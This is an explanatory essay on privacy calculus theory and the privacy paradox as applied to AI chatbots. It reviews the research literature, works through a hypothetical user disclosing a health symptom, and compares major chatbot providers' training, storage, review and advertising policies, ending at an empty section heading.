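# Privacy calculus and AI features: why people worry about privacy and keep using them

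## What the privacy calculus and the privacy paradox are

In its basic form, privacy calculus is the theory that people disclose personal information when they expect the benefits to outweigh the loss of privacy. Researchers first applied it to life offline, then to online shops and social networks, and now to AI features. These are product functions that run on an AI model, such as chatbots, voice assistants, companions and recommenders.

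Suppose a woman who says she does not trust chatbot companies finds a lump under her arm on a Friday evening. Her doctor's office is closed until Monday, so she describes the lump to a chatbot, adds her age, the medicine she takes and her mother's history of breast cancer, and asks whether she should worry. The privacy calculus describes this as a trade in which an answer that night is worth more to her than whatever might later happen to the record. An outsider might conclude that her distrust never meant much. The privacy paradox is the gap between the privacy concern people state and what they then disclose, use or protect. Researchers have argued for 25 years about whether it is really a paradox.

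### Concern, risk, disclosure and protection

Privacy concern is a stated worry about how others collect or use personal information, and researchers usually measure it on a rating scale. In *A longitudinal analysis of the privacy paradox*, Dienlin, Masur and Trepte treat it as partly an uneasy feeling that one's privacy might be under threat. *Rethinking the Trade-Off*, a review of 119 privacy calculus studies by Peng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), describes a distinction between "vertical" concern about the company that runs a service and "horizontal" concern about its other users. The woman with the lump has vertical concern, but she may have no fear that a neighbour will read her chat.

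Perceived risk is a person's own estimate of how likely and how bad the harm from a disclosure would be. It is narrower than concern because it applies to a particular act. Someone can rate their concern about data collection six out of seven on every question and still put the risk of mentioning one lump close to zero. Researchers sometimes conflate the two. Peng and colleagues found that researchers define and measure concern, risk and disclosure inconsistently, so two papers that both report an effect of "risk" may be based on different survey questions.

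Disclosure means giving personal information to a system, and how researchers measure it matters a lot. They can ask people whether they would disclose something (intended disclosure), ask whether they did (reported disclosure), or record them doing it (observed disclosure). The information can also be about someone else. The woman told the chatbot about her mother's cancer, and her mother had no say in it.

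A protective action is a step that limits exposure while use continues, such as opening a temporary chat, deleting the history or opting out of model training. These steps take time, which people also have to weigh. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) reports that students tended to give a chatbot sensitive information when they thought it needed that information for its answer, and that the effort of protecting the information also affected what they did. The woman's case fits this finding well, because she would get a worse answer about a lump if she left out sensitive facts such as her age and family history.

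### From offline behaviour to online shopping

The theory is older than the consumer internet. In 1977, Robert Laufer and Maxine Wolfe published "Privacy as a Concept and a Social Issue", which described what they called a calculus of behaviour in offline life. The costs they had in mind lay in the future. According to Peng and colleagues' summary, these costs came from people's uncertainty about how well they would be able to manage their information later and how society and technology would change.

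Mary Culnan and Pamela Armstrong gave the privacy calculus its usual modern form in 1999. Dienlin and colleagues credit them with the proposition that both costs and anticipated benefits affect whether people share personal information. Culnan and Armstrong's article also dealt with procedural fairness and impersonal trust, and so with how the organisation receiving the data behaves. Geschonke and Wein (2020), in *Privacy Paradox*, start from the same article and say that users of apps, websites and smart devices will share their data when they expect to gain more than they lose, whether the losses are tangible or intangible. Money lost to a fraudster would be a tangible loss, and embarrassment over a leaked diagnosis an intangible one.

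In 2006, Tamara Dinev and Paul Hart published a model of the privacy calculus for online purchases. They drew on the theory of reasoned action and the theory of planned behaviour, two psychological theories in which beliefs and attitudes shape intentions, which in turn shape behaviour. Their model includes two psychological factors that discourage a purchase, the buyer's beliefs about risk and the buyer's privacy concerns. By risk they meant the possibility of loss, and they had in mind opportunistic sellers who might, for instance, sell customer details to marketing firms or let insiders misuse them.

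This made the theory much easier to test, since a questionnaire can measure concern and perceived risk in a few minutes. Hanna Krasnova and colleagues applied similar cost variables to social networks in 2010, and most researchers since have used perceived risk, privacy concern or both. The results hold up moderately well. In *Privacy calculus, privacy paradox, and context collapse*, Masur and Ranzini closely repeated Krasnova's study and two others on online privacy. They found that 67.5% of the original effects were again significant and in the same direction, but only 32.5% replicated exactly.

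But a rating scale leaves out the unpredictable future, which Laufer and Wolfe put at the centre of the costs. It records how worried a person is today, and a "5" can come from someone with a considered estimate of what could happen or from someone with no idea. That omission was perhaps tolerable for an online bookshop in 2006, but it is more serious for a chatbot, because a company may find uses for a conversation that nobody had thought of when the user typed it.

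### The paradox and the 2007 study that established it

Kokolakis (2015), in *Privacy attitudes and privacy behaviour*, traces the name of the privacy paradox to a 2001 study by Barry Brown, who interviewed online shoppers and noticed "something of a 'privacy paradox'". The shoppers feared that too much information about them was accumulating, but they kept buying online and using loyalty cards for the discounts. In 2006 Susan Barnes used the phrase for young people on social networks. Solove (2021), in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, dates the name to a 2007 article, though the phrase was already in use.

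The 2007 article by Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne did most to establish the term, and it makes a neater comparison than Brown's interviews. In each of two studies, Norberg and colleagues first asked students how willing they would be to disclose specific pieces of personal information. Several weeks later, a market researcher asked the same students for the same kind of information. Kokolakis reports that the students disclosed significantly more than they had said they would.

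The second study used the same method to look for causes. Norberg and colleagues expected perceived risk to influence what people say they will disclose, and trust to influence what they actually disclose. They found support for the first effect but not the second. Risk therefore seems to affect how people answer a hypothetical question, but the study did not establish what affects their decision when someone actually asks for the information.

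The design compares each person's observed disclosure with that same person's earlier answer, a strength that many later studies lack. However, it tests the gap between intention and behaviour, while most people now use "the paradox" to mean the gap between concern and behaviour. A student with no privacy concerns could still have underestimated how much she would tell a market researcher. The participants were also students, and people may change their minds over several weeks for many reasons.

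Much weaker evidence is often treated as the same thing. Geschonke and Wein note that in 2019, three out of four people worldwide were at least somewhat concerned about their digital privacy, and internet users made almost 4.5 million Google searches a minute. These figures cannot show that the worried people were the ones searching, or that the searches revealed anything they minded revealing.

Dienlin and colleagues define the paradox more strictly, as the claim that people's concerns are *unrelated* to how much they share online. This version is easier to check because it implies that the correlation between concern and sharing is zero. Dienlin's team cites a 2017 meta-analysis by Lemi Baruh and colleagues, covering 37 studies, which found a correlation of −0.13, and a later meta-analysis that found −0.06. Both correlations are small but significantly different from zero, so the strict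 version is false on this evidence. More worried people do share less, but even the larger correlation means that concern accounts for under 2% of the variation in sharing between people. The everyday observation that many worried people share a lot still holds.

Solove thinks that observation needs no special explanation, because general attitudes and specific decisions about risk are different. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, attributes the behaviour to uncertainty about what will happen to the data.

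### Three behaviours under one name

The word "behaviour" in these definitions is too broad, because it covers three separate things. Solove includes two of them in the paradox, giving up personal data for very little and failing to take easy and inexpensive steps to protect it. Barth and de Jong (2017) emphasise the second in *The privacy paradox*, a review of 32 papers, where they describe users who claim to be very concerned yet do very little to protect their data. Other authors point to people using the service at all. A person can combine these three behaviours in almost any way.

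The first is using a feature. Solove describes a study of Gmail by Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler, from when Google scanned the content of its users' email. Respondents rated this kind of automated scanning 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness, yet only about 35% would pay anything for a service without it, and Strahilevitz and Kugler saw no evidence that concern was driving people to other providers. These findings concern whether people stay with a provider and don't show what they wrote in their emails. Leaving also has drawbacks, such as having to give every contact a new address.

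The second is disclosing a particular fact. In the classic experiment, from 2000, Sarah Spiekermann, Jens Grossklags and Bettina Berendt had people shop in an online store where an animated 3-D sales bot asked them questions. Many of the questions were personal and had little to do with the purchase; Cofone mentions one about how conceited the shopper was. Participants had to sign an agreement to the sale of their data to an anonymous entity. Most answered so freely that a single session was enough to build a fairly revealing profile, and for many this contrasted sharply with the attitudes they had reported beforehand. Because the researchers observed what people disclosed, the experiment is better evidence than a questionnaire, although people in a controlled study may trust the researchers more than they would trust a shop.

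The third behaviour is protective action. In a survey Alessandro Acquisti and Jens Grossklags published in 2005, nearly 90% of participants said they were moderately or very concerned about privacy. Yet only 25.9% of those particularly worried about credit-card fraud and identity theft used credit alerts, and 62.5% of those who agreed that individuals should protect their own privacy with technology never used encryption. These self-reported behaviours are hard to read as indifference, because people can value privacy without knowing how to encrypt an email.

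How much people disclose can also vary independently of what they do to protect their privacy. In a survey that Kokolakis reviews, Zeynep Tufekci found that students on social networks who worried about unwanted readers changed who could see their posts but did not disclose less. Their behavior looks paradoxical if only disclosure is measured, but their protective action was roughly what worried people should take. Tufekci's pattern is not a general rule, since a later study of Facebook users found that the share of their posts open to a large audience was unrelated to their general privacy attitudes. The mismatch may also run in reverse. In *Is There a Reverse Privacy Paradox?*, Colnago, Cranor and Acquisti (2023) looked for Americans who are dismissive about privacy but protect it anyway.

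The woman with the lump used the chatbot and disclosed a medical fact. If she used a temporary chat, she also took a step to protect her privacy. Her brother might use the same chatbot ten times a day for recipes and never mention his health. If a survey's only question were "Do you use AI chatbots?", both would give the same answer.

### Where a disclosure can go

With a loyalty card, the shopper knows roughly what the shop learns, namely what was in the basket. An AI feature can take the same few sentences through many more steps:

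- Prompt: the user types or speaks, and the words reach the provider.
- Storage: the provider keeps a record of the conversation, for days or for years.
- Human review: an employee or contractor reads some of it, for example to check for abuse or to grade the answers.
- Training: the provider uses the conversation to build or adjust a model.
- Memory: the product keeps facts about the user and reuses them in later conversations.
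- Inference: the system concludes something that the user did not state. From the mother's breast cancer it might infer that the daughter has a raised genetic risk.
- Advertising: the provider uses what the person said, or what the system inferred, to choose which ads to show.
- Sharing: the provider passes data to another company, or to a court or government agency.

The steps and their order vary by product, and providers differ in what they do at each one. The woman sees the prompt. She may also notice the memory, if the chatbot mentions her lump a month later when she asks about running shoes. Most of the rest is opaque processing, meaning storage, human review, training, inference or sharing that a user cannot observe when disclosing. She knows fairly well what she wants from the answer, but she has to guess at most of the ways that disclosing might harm her.

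## How the trade-off is modelled, and the rival explanations

The simplest version of the privacy calculus is a rule with four terms. A person discloses something if

B − pL − c > 0

B is the benefit she expects, and p is the chance of harm as she perceives it. L is how bad that harm would be, and c is the discomfort of exposure itself, which she feels even if no harm follows. Together, p and L make up her perceived risk. The rule has no term for stated concern. A worried person probably has a high L or a high c, but she has a reason to stay silent only if her perceived risk and discomfort together outweigh the benefit.

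Suppose, using invented numbers, that the woman with the lump values an answer on Friday night at 5 points. She thinks there is a 2% chance that the record of the chat will hurt her, perhaps by reaching an insurer, and she rates that harm at 100 points. Describing her body to a company also makes her uneasy, which takes off another 1.5 points. The total is 5 − (0.02 × 100) − 1.5 = +1.5, so she discloses. She could still truthfully tell a survey that she is very concerned, without contradicting what she does, because the harm she has in mind is twenty times as large as the benefit but she thinks it unlikely.

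But if the risk were 4% instead of 2%, the total would be −0.5 and she would stay silent. Hardly anyone could tell those two risks apart when the harm depends on what a company does with a chat log years later. The subtraction also assumes that she can put relief, embarrassment and money on one scale. Peng and colleagues doubt that people can always do this. They liken weighing an emotional gain against a loss of information to comparing an apple with an egg, and expect people to use rules of thumb or feelings instead.

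### Why skipped protection is harder to explain

Suppose that the chatbot offers a temporary chat. Opening one takes 0.2 points of effort and halves the risk to 1%. The total becomes 5 − 1 − 1.5 − 0.2 = 2.3, 0.8 more than before, so the rule predicts that she will open one.

Many people in her position don't use such protections, and this is a bigger problem for the theory than their continued chatting. A large enough benefit can justify almost any disclosure. But she gets the same answer about the lump with or without the temporary chat, so the benefit, B, is the same either way. The choice depends only on whether a 1-point cut in expected harm is worth 0.2 points of effort.

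A defender of the theory could reply that a temporary chat may switch off the product's memory, and that the lost record could be worth more than 0.8 to her if she wants to follow up next week. She may also think the risk was under 0.4% to begin with, in which case halving it isn't worth the effort. Or she may not know that the option exists. A researcher could check each of these claims.

Acquisti (2004) modelled this kind of choice formally in *Privacy in Electronic Commerce and the Economics of Immediate Gratification*. A person about to make a transaction picks a technology, which may or may not protect her privacy, or abandons the transaction. Each option has payoffs, probabilities and costs, and a rational person takes the one with the highest total. Acquisti described the model's equation as a map of privacy trade-offs "that no human agent would be actually able to use". People lack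 much of the information it requires and could not process all of it if they had it. Even someone who had the information and could process it might act against her own better judgment.

### Present bias and bounded rationality

Acquisti attributes that last failure to present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. He borrowed a standard economic model in which a person multiplies every future cost and benefit by a number β between 0 and 1. Someone with a β of 1 has no present bias, and someone with a β of ½ counts anything after today at half its value.

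The model explains how an honest survey answer can differ from later behaviour. Suppose a survey asks someone in January whether she would spend an hour in March locking down her accounts to avoid trouble in June. The effort and the trouble both lie in the future, so she gives each half its full weight, and the hour looks worthwhile. In March she gives the effort its full weight but the trouble still only half, so she puts the task off, even though her view of the risk has not changed.

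Acquisti worked through a longer case, also with invented numbers. Protection costs 5 in the first period, 6 in the second and 8 in the third. Someone who goes without it faces an expected loss of 7, 9 or 15 in the period that follows. A person without present bias pays 5 at once, because 5 is less than 7. A person with a β of ½ halves the future loss, so she compares 5 with 3.5 and waits, then compares 6 with 4.5 and waits again. In the third period she compares 8 with 7.5 and still does nothing, so she faces the expected loss of 15. Someone who knows that she procrastinates foresees that she wouldn't act in the third period, so she pays 6 in the second, but she still doesn't act in the first. People can therefore put off protection even when they believe the risk is large and growing.

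The same bias makes people disclose sooner. In another of Acquisti's examples, a loyalty card gives a shopper a discount of 2 when she joins but costs her 1 in every later period, because the shop uses what it knows about her to charge her more. A patient shopper waits until just before the end to join and gains overall, while a present-biased one is willing to join immediately and loses overall.

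How much present bias explains depends on how much effort the protection takes. With a β of ½, the woman with the lump would still open the temporary chat, because the 0.2 points of effort now is less than half of the 1 point of expected harm it removes. She would skip it only if her β were below 0.2, which is extreme. If the protection were in a settings menu and took 0.6 points of effort, she would approve of it in a survey and then skip it. Present bias therefore better explains why people neglect settings menus than why they neglect a button on the main screen.

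It also implies that people who know their own weakness should pay to commit themselves in advance, as some gamblers leave their credit cards at home. Cofone tested this against another explanation, that people hold back because they don't know what will happen to their data. If so, they should pay to keep their options open. He offered 357 Americans a choice between a $7 Starbucks voucher, which meant a promotional website would publish their name and favourite drink, and a $5 voucher with nothing published. They could choose at once or wait a week for more information about the website. One group lost a dollar from either voucher if they waited, and another lost a dollar if they chose at once.

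When waiting cost a dollar, 14.4% of people waited, while 10% locked in the private voucher when choosing at once cost a dollar. Cofone takes this as a sign that people value flexibility more than commitment, but the difference is between 17 people and 12, and chance could easily produce it. He puts more weight on a larger shift, from 21.8% of people waiting when neither choice carried a charge to 60.8% when choosing at once cost a dollar. But people in that group got a dollar more if they waited, and many may simply have wanted the dollar. Nobody received a voucher at the moment of choosing, so there was also little immediate temptation to trigger present bias. I would not count the experiment as strong evidence against present bias, and Cofone allows that temptation may draw people to an app in the first place.

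A separate problem is bounded rationality, people's limited ability to work out the best option even when they have the facts. Acquisti compares privacy to smoking, where young smokers understand the long-term danger but don't fully grasp how each cigarette adds to it. Similarly, the woman's age, her medicine and her mother's cancer may each seem harmless to mention, though together they identify her and reveal a lot about her health.

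If people rely on shortcuts, details that have no bearing on benefit or risk should affect what they do. In experiments reported in *What is privacy worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2010) found that people put markedly different values on the privacy of their data depending on the order in which they considered the options. Present bias alone gives no reason to expect this. Acquisti and Grossklags (2005) point out that evidence of such biases would not necessarily mean that people act recklessly or against their own interests.

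### Ignorance and resignation

Some people may weigh the risks and benefits well enough but start from false beliefs. Solove cites a 2005 survey by Joseph Turow and colleagues in which 75% of people wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy would not share their information with other sites and companies. Someone who believes this will underestimate p and has no reason to look for a protective setting, because she thinks she is already protected.

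If ignorance is the main cause, people should behave differently once they learn the facts. The evidence Solove collects on this is mixed. Chris Hoofnagle and Jennifer Urban found that people with middling privacy attitudes made choices closer to those of the most privacy-minded group after learning that legal protections they had assumed did not exist. In a 2011 shopping experiment, people who could see information about each shop's privacy protections paid an average of $15.88 for a vibrator, only 4% more than the $15.26 paid by people who saw none. In a 2019 study of phone apps, participants with technical backgrounds and above-average knowledge of the risks were still unwilling to pay for privacy. Ignorance probably accounts for some of the behaviour, but informing people does not seem to change it much. Information also helps less when nobody can tell people how likely harm is, as is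 often the case when data processing is opaque.

Resignation could explain why knowledge makes so little difference. Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, describe resigned people as wanting control over what companies know about them but feeling unable to get it. Indifferent people don't want that control, but they are hard to tell apart from resigned people because both leave their settings alone. Draper and Turow consider resignation a rational response to corporate surveillance and argue that ordinary corporate practices encourage it.

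Solove agrees that this cynicism is rational, because managing one's own privacy "does not scale". Reading one privacy notice takes a few minutes, but Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimate that reading every relevant notice would take about 201 hours a year. Even Solove, who studies privacy, says he gave up on opting out of mail-order catalogues because they kept multiplying. Other researchers have suggested that such cynicism helps people with weak internet skills cope, but Solove thinks it is a reasonable conclusion for anyone, however skilled.

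The decision rule can also account for resignation. The temporary chat was worthwhile for the woman because she believed it would halve her risk. Suppose she thinks instead that the company keeps a copy anyway, or that data brokers already know her family history. She might then expect the temporary chat to cut the risk only from 2% to 1.9%. That reduction is worth 0.1 points to her, less than the 0.2 points she would lose by using the temporary chat, so she doesn't bother.

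Resignation and present bias can be told apart by what leads people to protect their privacy. A present-biased person should use a protection more when a company makes it easier, for example by replacing a settings menu with a button. A resigned person should hardly respond to the button but should respond to good evidence that the protection works. Her failure to complain is also poor evidence that she is content. In an interview published by the University of Sydney, Draper said that feeling powerless could discourage people from acting on privacy, alone or together.

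### Solove's argument that there is nothing to explain

Present bias, ignorance and resignation are attempts to explain a gap between attitudes and behaviour, but Solove denies that the gap exists. He argues that a general attitude is a view of how much privacy matters across a person's whole life, and often in other people's lives, while a disclosure is a decision about the risk of giving one piece of information to one recipient at one moment. Someone may happily give a shop her address for a dollar off but would never give it to a stalker. She may also want little privacy for herself and still think everyone should have a right to it.

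Solove applies this to a German experiment in which people bought a DVD from one of two online shops. The cheaper shop charged one euro less but asked for the buyer's date of birth and monthly income. Three-quarters of the participants said they had a very strong interest in data protection, but nearly all chose the cheaper shop. The experimenters concluded that people were unwilling to pay for privacy. Solove argues more narrowly that they were unwilling to pay a euro to keep their income from a shop that had to follow strict European privacy law. They may well have thought that sharing it could do them little harm.

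Solove finds the same attention to risk in Tufekci's survey of students on social networks. Many students openly listed their religion, politics and sexual orientation. But the odds of listing a phone number were three times as high for men as for women, even after Tufekci controlled for privacy concerns. Solove attributes this to women being able to picture the unwanted calls more easily.

He mainly criticises commentators who treat behaviour as a revealed preference, meaning that what people choose when the consequences are real shows what they truly value. These commentators conclude that people value privacy very little, and some add that privacy needs less regulation. The decision rule shows why this doesn't follow. If the woman with the lump discloses when B is 5, an observer learns only that her costs were less than 5, which could mean 4.9 or close to zero.

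I think Solove is right about general attitudes, but his argument doesn't cover every case. Someone who says on Monday that she would never describe a symptom to a chatbot, and then does so on Friday, has acted against a specific statement about the same information and recipient. The students in Norberg and colleagues' 2007 study did something close to this when they told a market researcher more than they had said they would. If Solove is right, the gap between what people say and do should shrink as survey questions get closer to the actual choice, and mismatched questions should account for much of the paradox in questionnaire research. His argument about attitudes also does little to explain why people skip easy protections, which he attributes to resignation.

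### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum understands privacy differently. In her theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information is acceptable when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. Judging a flow requires knowing whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what type it is, and on what terms it is passed on, such as in confidence or by legal order.

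When the woman tells her doctor about her mother's breast cancer, the flow of information is ordinary, because patients are supposed to tell doctors their family history and doctors are supposed to keep it confidential. If she types the same sentence into a chatbot, a company receives it on different terms. If the company then uses it to choose which ads she sees, the purpose has changed too. She can object to the ads even if she is certain they will never harm her.

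A defender of the privacy calculus could count that objection as part of c, the discomfort of exposure. But the calculus doesn't explain why c should be small when a doctor hears the sentence and large when an advertiser uses it. Contextual integrity does, and it also explains how people can share a great deal and still care about privacy. Solove quotes Kirsten Martin and Nissenbaum's view that people lose privacy by sharing information "only if ceded or disclosed inappropriately".

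The theory is less useful for predicting what people will do, because it describes which information flows are acceptable. The woman may well decide that a flow is unacceptable and go ahead anyway because her doctor's office is closed. The norms for chatbots are also unsettled. Describing a lump to a chatbot at night is partly like seeing a doctor and partly like searching the web, which have very different rules. Nissenbaum takes the norms from the established institution that the new service most resembles, which in this case would arguably be medicine, with its duty of confidentiality.

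### Whether the calculus can be proved wrong

A common criticism of the privacy calculus is that it fits any behaviour. If we infer the benefit, B, from the woman's choice, we can explain either disclosure or silence by adjusting B, so no choice could contradict the theory. The 5 points in the worked example are open to this criticism because they were not fixed in advance.

The best way to test the privacy calculus is to measure perceived benefits and risks before people choose, or to vary them one at a time. A researcher could offer two groups the same chatbot, with the same benefits, but tell one group that the company deletes chats after a day and the other that it keeps them for ten years. If everyone understood the terms, thought the longer storage riskier and still disclosed just as much, that would count against the theory. Temporary chat is also a good test, because a large benefit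 from using the chatbot can't explain why someone skips the temporary mode.

Beke, Eggers and colleagues (2022), in *Consumers' privacy calculus*, developed an index based on how good or bad people think the consequences of data collection will be, and how uncertain those consequences are. In their example, car insurance that tracks driving, the discount is certain. Cofone's voucher experiment comes close to isolating c, because he told participants that the website would list only their names and favourite drinks. In the group that faced no extra charges, a quarter still took the $5 voucher immediately over the $7 one. They appear to have given up $2 just to avoid exposure, though some may have distrusted the promise.

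The theory's predictions do sometimes fail, which is an answer to the charge. Peng and colleagues report that researchers have repeatedly found that cost measures don't reliably predict disclosure, and Masur and Ranzini replicated only some of the effects they retested. Many of the tests are also indirect. Peng and colleagues cite Kezer and colleagues' criticism that the usual statistical methods estimate the effects of benefits and risks separately, when the theory is about whether one exceeds the other.

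But the terms can be measured only if people place a fairly stable value on privacy. Cofone cites an experiment in which people wanted more than five times as much money to let their information become public as they would pay to keep it private, compared with a typical ratio of about three for other goods. If the value of privacy depends this much on how a researcher asks, there may be no single L or c to put into the rule.

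Knijnenburg, Raybourn and colleagues (2017), in *Death to the Privacy Calculus?*, make the related objection that privacy decisions are often "anything but calculated". A defender of the model can accept this and claim only that people behave roughly as if they had weighed the risks and benefits. That claim can still be tested, but it no longer describes how people decide.

These explanations lead to different predictions, but several can be true at once, because the same person may be ignorant about one app and resigned about another.

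| Explanation | Distinguishing prediction |
|---|---|
| Privacy calculus | Disclosure falls when perceived risk rises and the benefit stays the same. People use protection that is cheap and effective. |
| Present bias (Acquisti) | People agree to protection that starts later but skip the same step today. Some pay to commit themselves. |
| Bounded rationality (Acquisti) | Order and complexity change choices even when benefit and risk stay the same. |
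| Unknown odds (Cofone) | People pay to postpone a choice or to be able to reverse it. |
| Ignorance of data practices | Behaviour changes when people learn what companies do with their data. |
| Resignation (Draper and Turow) | Making protection easier changes little. Evidence that it works changes more. |
| Contextual integrity (Nissenbaum) | People object to a new recipient or new terms even when they expect no harm. |
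| General attitudes differ from specific choices (Solove) | The gap shrinks as survey questions come closer to the actual choice. |

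## What users cannot see: policies and technical audits

In the worked example, the woman with the lump put her chance of harm at 2%, but she had no good way to estimate it. Opaque processing makes p hard to estimate, lets L grow after she has chosen, and creates harms that her calculation leaves out.

### Unknown odds

Ambiguity means that harm is possible but its odds are unknown. The woman's situation is more like betting on a coin that a stranger may have bent than betting on a fair coin, where the odds are known. Suppose she can tell only that her chance of harm is between 0% and 4%. The other invented numbers stay the same, with B at 5, L at 100 and c at 1.5.

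| Assumed chance of harm | B − pL − c | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (best case) | 5 − 0 − 1.5 = +3.5 | Disclose |
| 2% (midpoint) | 5 − 2 − 1.5 = +1.5 | Disclose |
| 4% (worst case) | 5 − 4 − 1.5 = −0.5 | Withhold |

If she goes by the midpoint, she describes the lump. Her sister might have the same facts, want the answer as much and dread a leak as much, but go by the worst case and say nothing. Neither has miscalculated, and both might give the same answers on a privacy concern scale.

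Most people probably fall somewhere between the sisters. If a person gives the worst case a weight of w and the best case a weight of 1 − w, her total is 3.5 − 4w, which is negative only when w is above 0.875. With these numbers, ambiguity stops only very cautious people from disclosing. The width of the range also matters. If the company published enough for the more cautious sister to narrow the range to between 1% and 3%, her worst case would be +0.5 and she would disclose, although the midpoint would still be 2%. Better information could therefore increase disclosure without making anyone safer.

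Ambiguity also changes how much a protection is worth to each person. Suppose a temporary chat halves the risk and takes 0.2 points of effort. It raises the sister's worst case from −0.5 to +1.3, so she can now ask her question. The woman, who uses the midpoint, gains 0.8 points, as before. Someone who assumes the best case gets no benefit from the temporary chat and loses the 0.2 points of effort.

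In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) makes a similar argument about the privacy paradox. He thinks people who cannot judge how a company will treat a conversation disclose too much when the interface feels safe and too little when they have doubts. Because this explanation covers both behaviours, it risks fitting any result, as critics say of the privacy calculus. A researcher could test it by making a chatbot feel safer without changing its data practices and checking whether people disclose more.

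### Later uses, inferences and other people

The rule sets L at 100, which assumes the woman knew on Friday night the worst harm her record could ever cause. If later uses made the harm twice as bad, L would be 200 and her total at 2% would fall to −0.5, the same as if the odds had doubled. Laufer and Wolfe worried about this unpredictable future in 1977.

Advertising shows how quickly a company's plans can change. Christakis writes that in May 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called combining ads with AI "uniquely unsettling" and described ads as a last resort. OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026. If a user has personalised ads and memory switched on, past chats can now influence which ads appear. A fact that ChatGPT stored in 2024 could therefore help to select an ad in 2026, which the user had little reason to expect when typing it.

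Companies can also limit how a new policy applies to older data. When Anthropic began training on consumer chats by default in 2025, it applied the change only to new chats and to old ones that users resumed. Accidents can expose data regardless of when users shared it. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, September 2026) reported a kind of leak that few people would have thought of when they uploaded a picture.

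Inference causes a different problem, because L depends on what a company learns as well as on what the user types. Suppose the woman leaves out that she has diabetes but mentions that she takes insulin. She has hidden almost nothing and made her question slightly harder to answer. OpenAI already makes inferences of this general kind to protect children. According to its *Ads in ChatGPT*, as of 23 October 2026, the company tries to keep ads away from them by predicting which users are under 18. The signals include how long an account has existed, when the person typically uses it and what topics they discuss.

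If the inferred facts made the possible harm 50% worse, L would be 150 and the woman's total at 2% would drop to +0.5. But inference can also make people more willing to disclose. Someone who expects the system to infer a fact anyway gains little by withholding it and may get a worse answer.

The rule also counts only the user's own losses. Suppose the disclosure is worth +1.5 points to the woman, but her mother loses 2 points in expected harm and unease. Together they lose 0.5, yet under the rule the woman should still disclose. Economists call a loss that falls on someone outside the decision an externality. Telling the woman more about her own risk would not remove it.

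In its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* of 10 August 2026, Google acknowledges that it processes personal data about people other than the user, for example when a user asks Gemini to summarise an email from a named contact. It asks users to get permission before recording anyone in a live voice chat. Christakis points out that voice modes, unlike typed prompts, can also pick up background conversations. People nearby might then disclose their own information.

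### What the providers' documents allow

Christakis, a law professor at the University Grenoble Alpes, compared five services: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Between 1 and 23 February 2026 he collected their privacy policies, terms, help pages, settings screens and public announcements. He limited the comparison to text chats by adults on consumer plans. Where the documents were unclear, he recorded that as a finding rather than guessing. His method shows what companies tell the public and what rights they reserve, but not whether they follow their own rules.

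He states in his summary that every major provider trains on consumer chats by default, but the detailed comparison shows that DeepSeek's policy allows training without making the default clear. Beyond these five, *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI among the chatbots that collect conversations to improve their responses.

More recent pages exist for three of the five services. For ChatGPT, they include OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, as of 4 November 2026. For Claude, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives storage periods as of 10 July 2026. For Gemini, *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026) reports that Keep Activity, the setting that allows training, was on by default for adults with personal accounts, according to Google's help pages on 8 November. The other entries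 below come from the Google notice of August 2026, the OpenAI advertising page of October 2026 and, where marked "Feb", Christakis.

| Chatbot | Training on consumer chats | Storage | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On by default for Free, Plus and Pro | Temporary chats: up to 30 days | On Free and Go plans in some regions |
| Gemini | On by default for adults | Saved chats: 18 months unless the user changes the setting. Temporary chats: 72 hours. Reviewed chats: up to 3 years | Google does not use chats to show ads |
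| Claude | On by default (Feb) | Up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training. Deleted chats: gone within 30 days | No ads (Feb) |
| Grok | On by default (Feb) | Private chats: about 30 days, with exceptions (Feb) | No ads in the chat itself (Feb) |
| DeepSeek | Allowed, default unclear (Feb) | No clear period for chats that staff review (Feb) | No ads mentioned (Feb) |

Accounts of Claude's default training setting differ. In its summary of *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic wrote that users "can now opt in" to training. Christakis describes a switch that was already on, inside a screen that existing users had to accept by 28 September 2025. Someone who clicked through without touching the switch agreed to training, but that click is weak evidence of what the person wanted. Researchers who treat such settings as revealed preferences risk measuring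 how people respond to a screen instead.

#### The price of opting out

According to the documents, whether protection lowers the benefit, B, depends on the product. The worked example assumed that it doesn't. A ChatGPT user can turn off training and keep her whole chat history. If a Gemini user turns off Keep Activity, Google saves her future chats for only a short period. Opting out lowers B for her because she can't come back next week to the conversation about her lump.

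The privacy calculus therefore predicts that, among people who know about the settings and are equally worried, a larger share of ChatGPT users than Gemini users will opt out. If the rates were the same, resignation or ignorance would seem a better explanation than the drawbacks of opting out. To test this, the companies would have to release their opt-out rates, and researchers would need to account for differences between the two groups of users.

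Opting out also does not keep all of a user's data out of training. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a separate setting for some of the data it handles. Christakis found the same feedback exception at Grok. At Anthropic, opting out cannot remove a chat from a model already trained on it.

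Resigned users who believe that the settings do nothing are too pessimistic about training, since opting out stops the main use of their future chats. They are closer to the truth about human review, because Google may still have reviewers read chats to protect the company, its users and the public when Keep Activity is off.

#### Human readers

All five companies reserve the right to have people read conversations. Google is the most direct about this, telling users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. It keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if users delete their activity. Anthropic keeps chats for up to two years if its automated systems flag them as breaking its rules, and keeps the scores from those systems for up to seven years.

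Google disconnects chats from the user's account before it sends them to outside reviewers. This lowers the risk, though Christakis notes that names and unusual details in the text can still identify someone. He also found that providers rarely explain when they select a chat for review. A user who reads the policy can learn that reviewers read some chats, but not whether they read one in a hundred or one in a million, so her range for p stays wide.

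#### Advertising and sale

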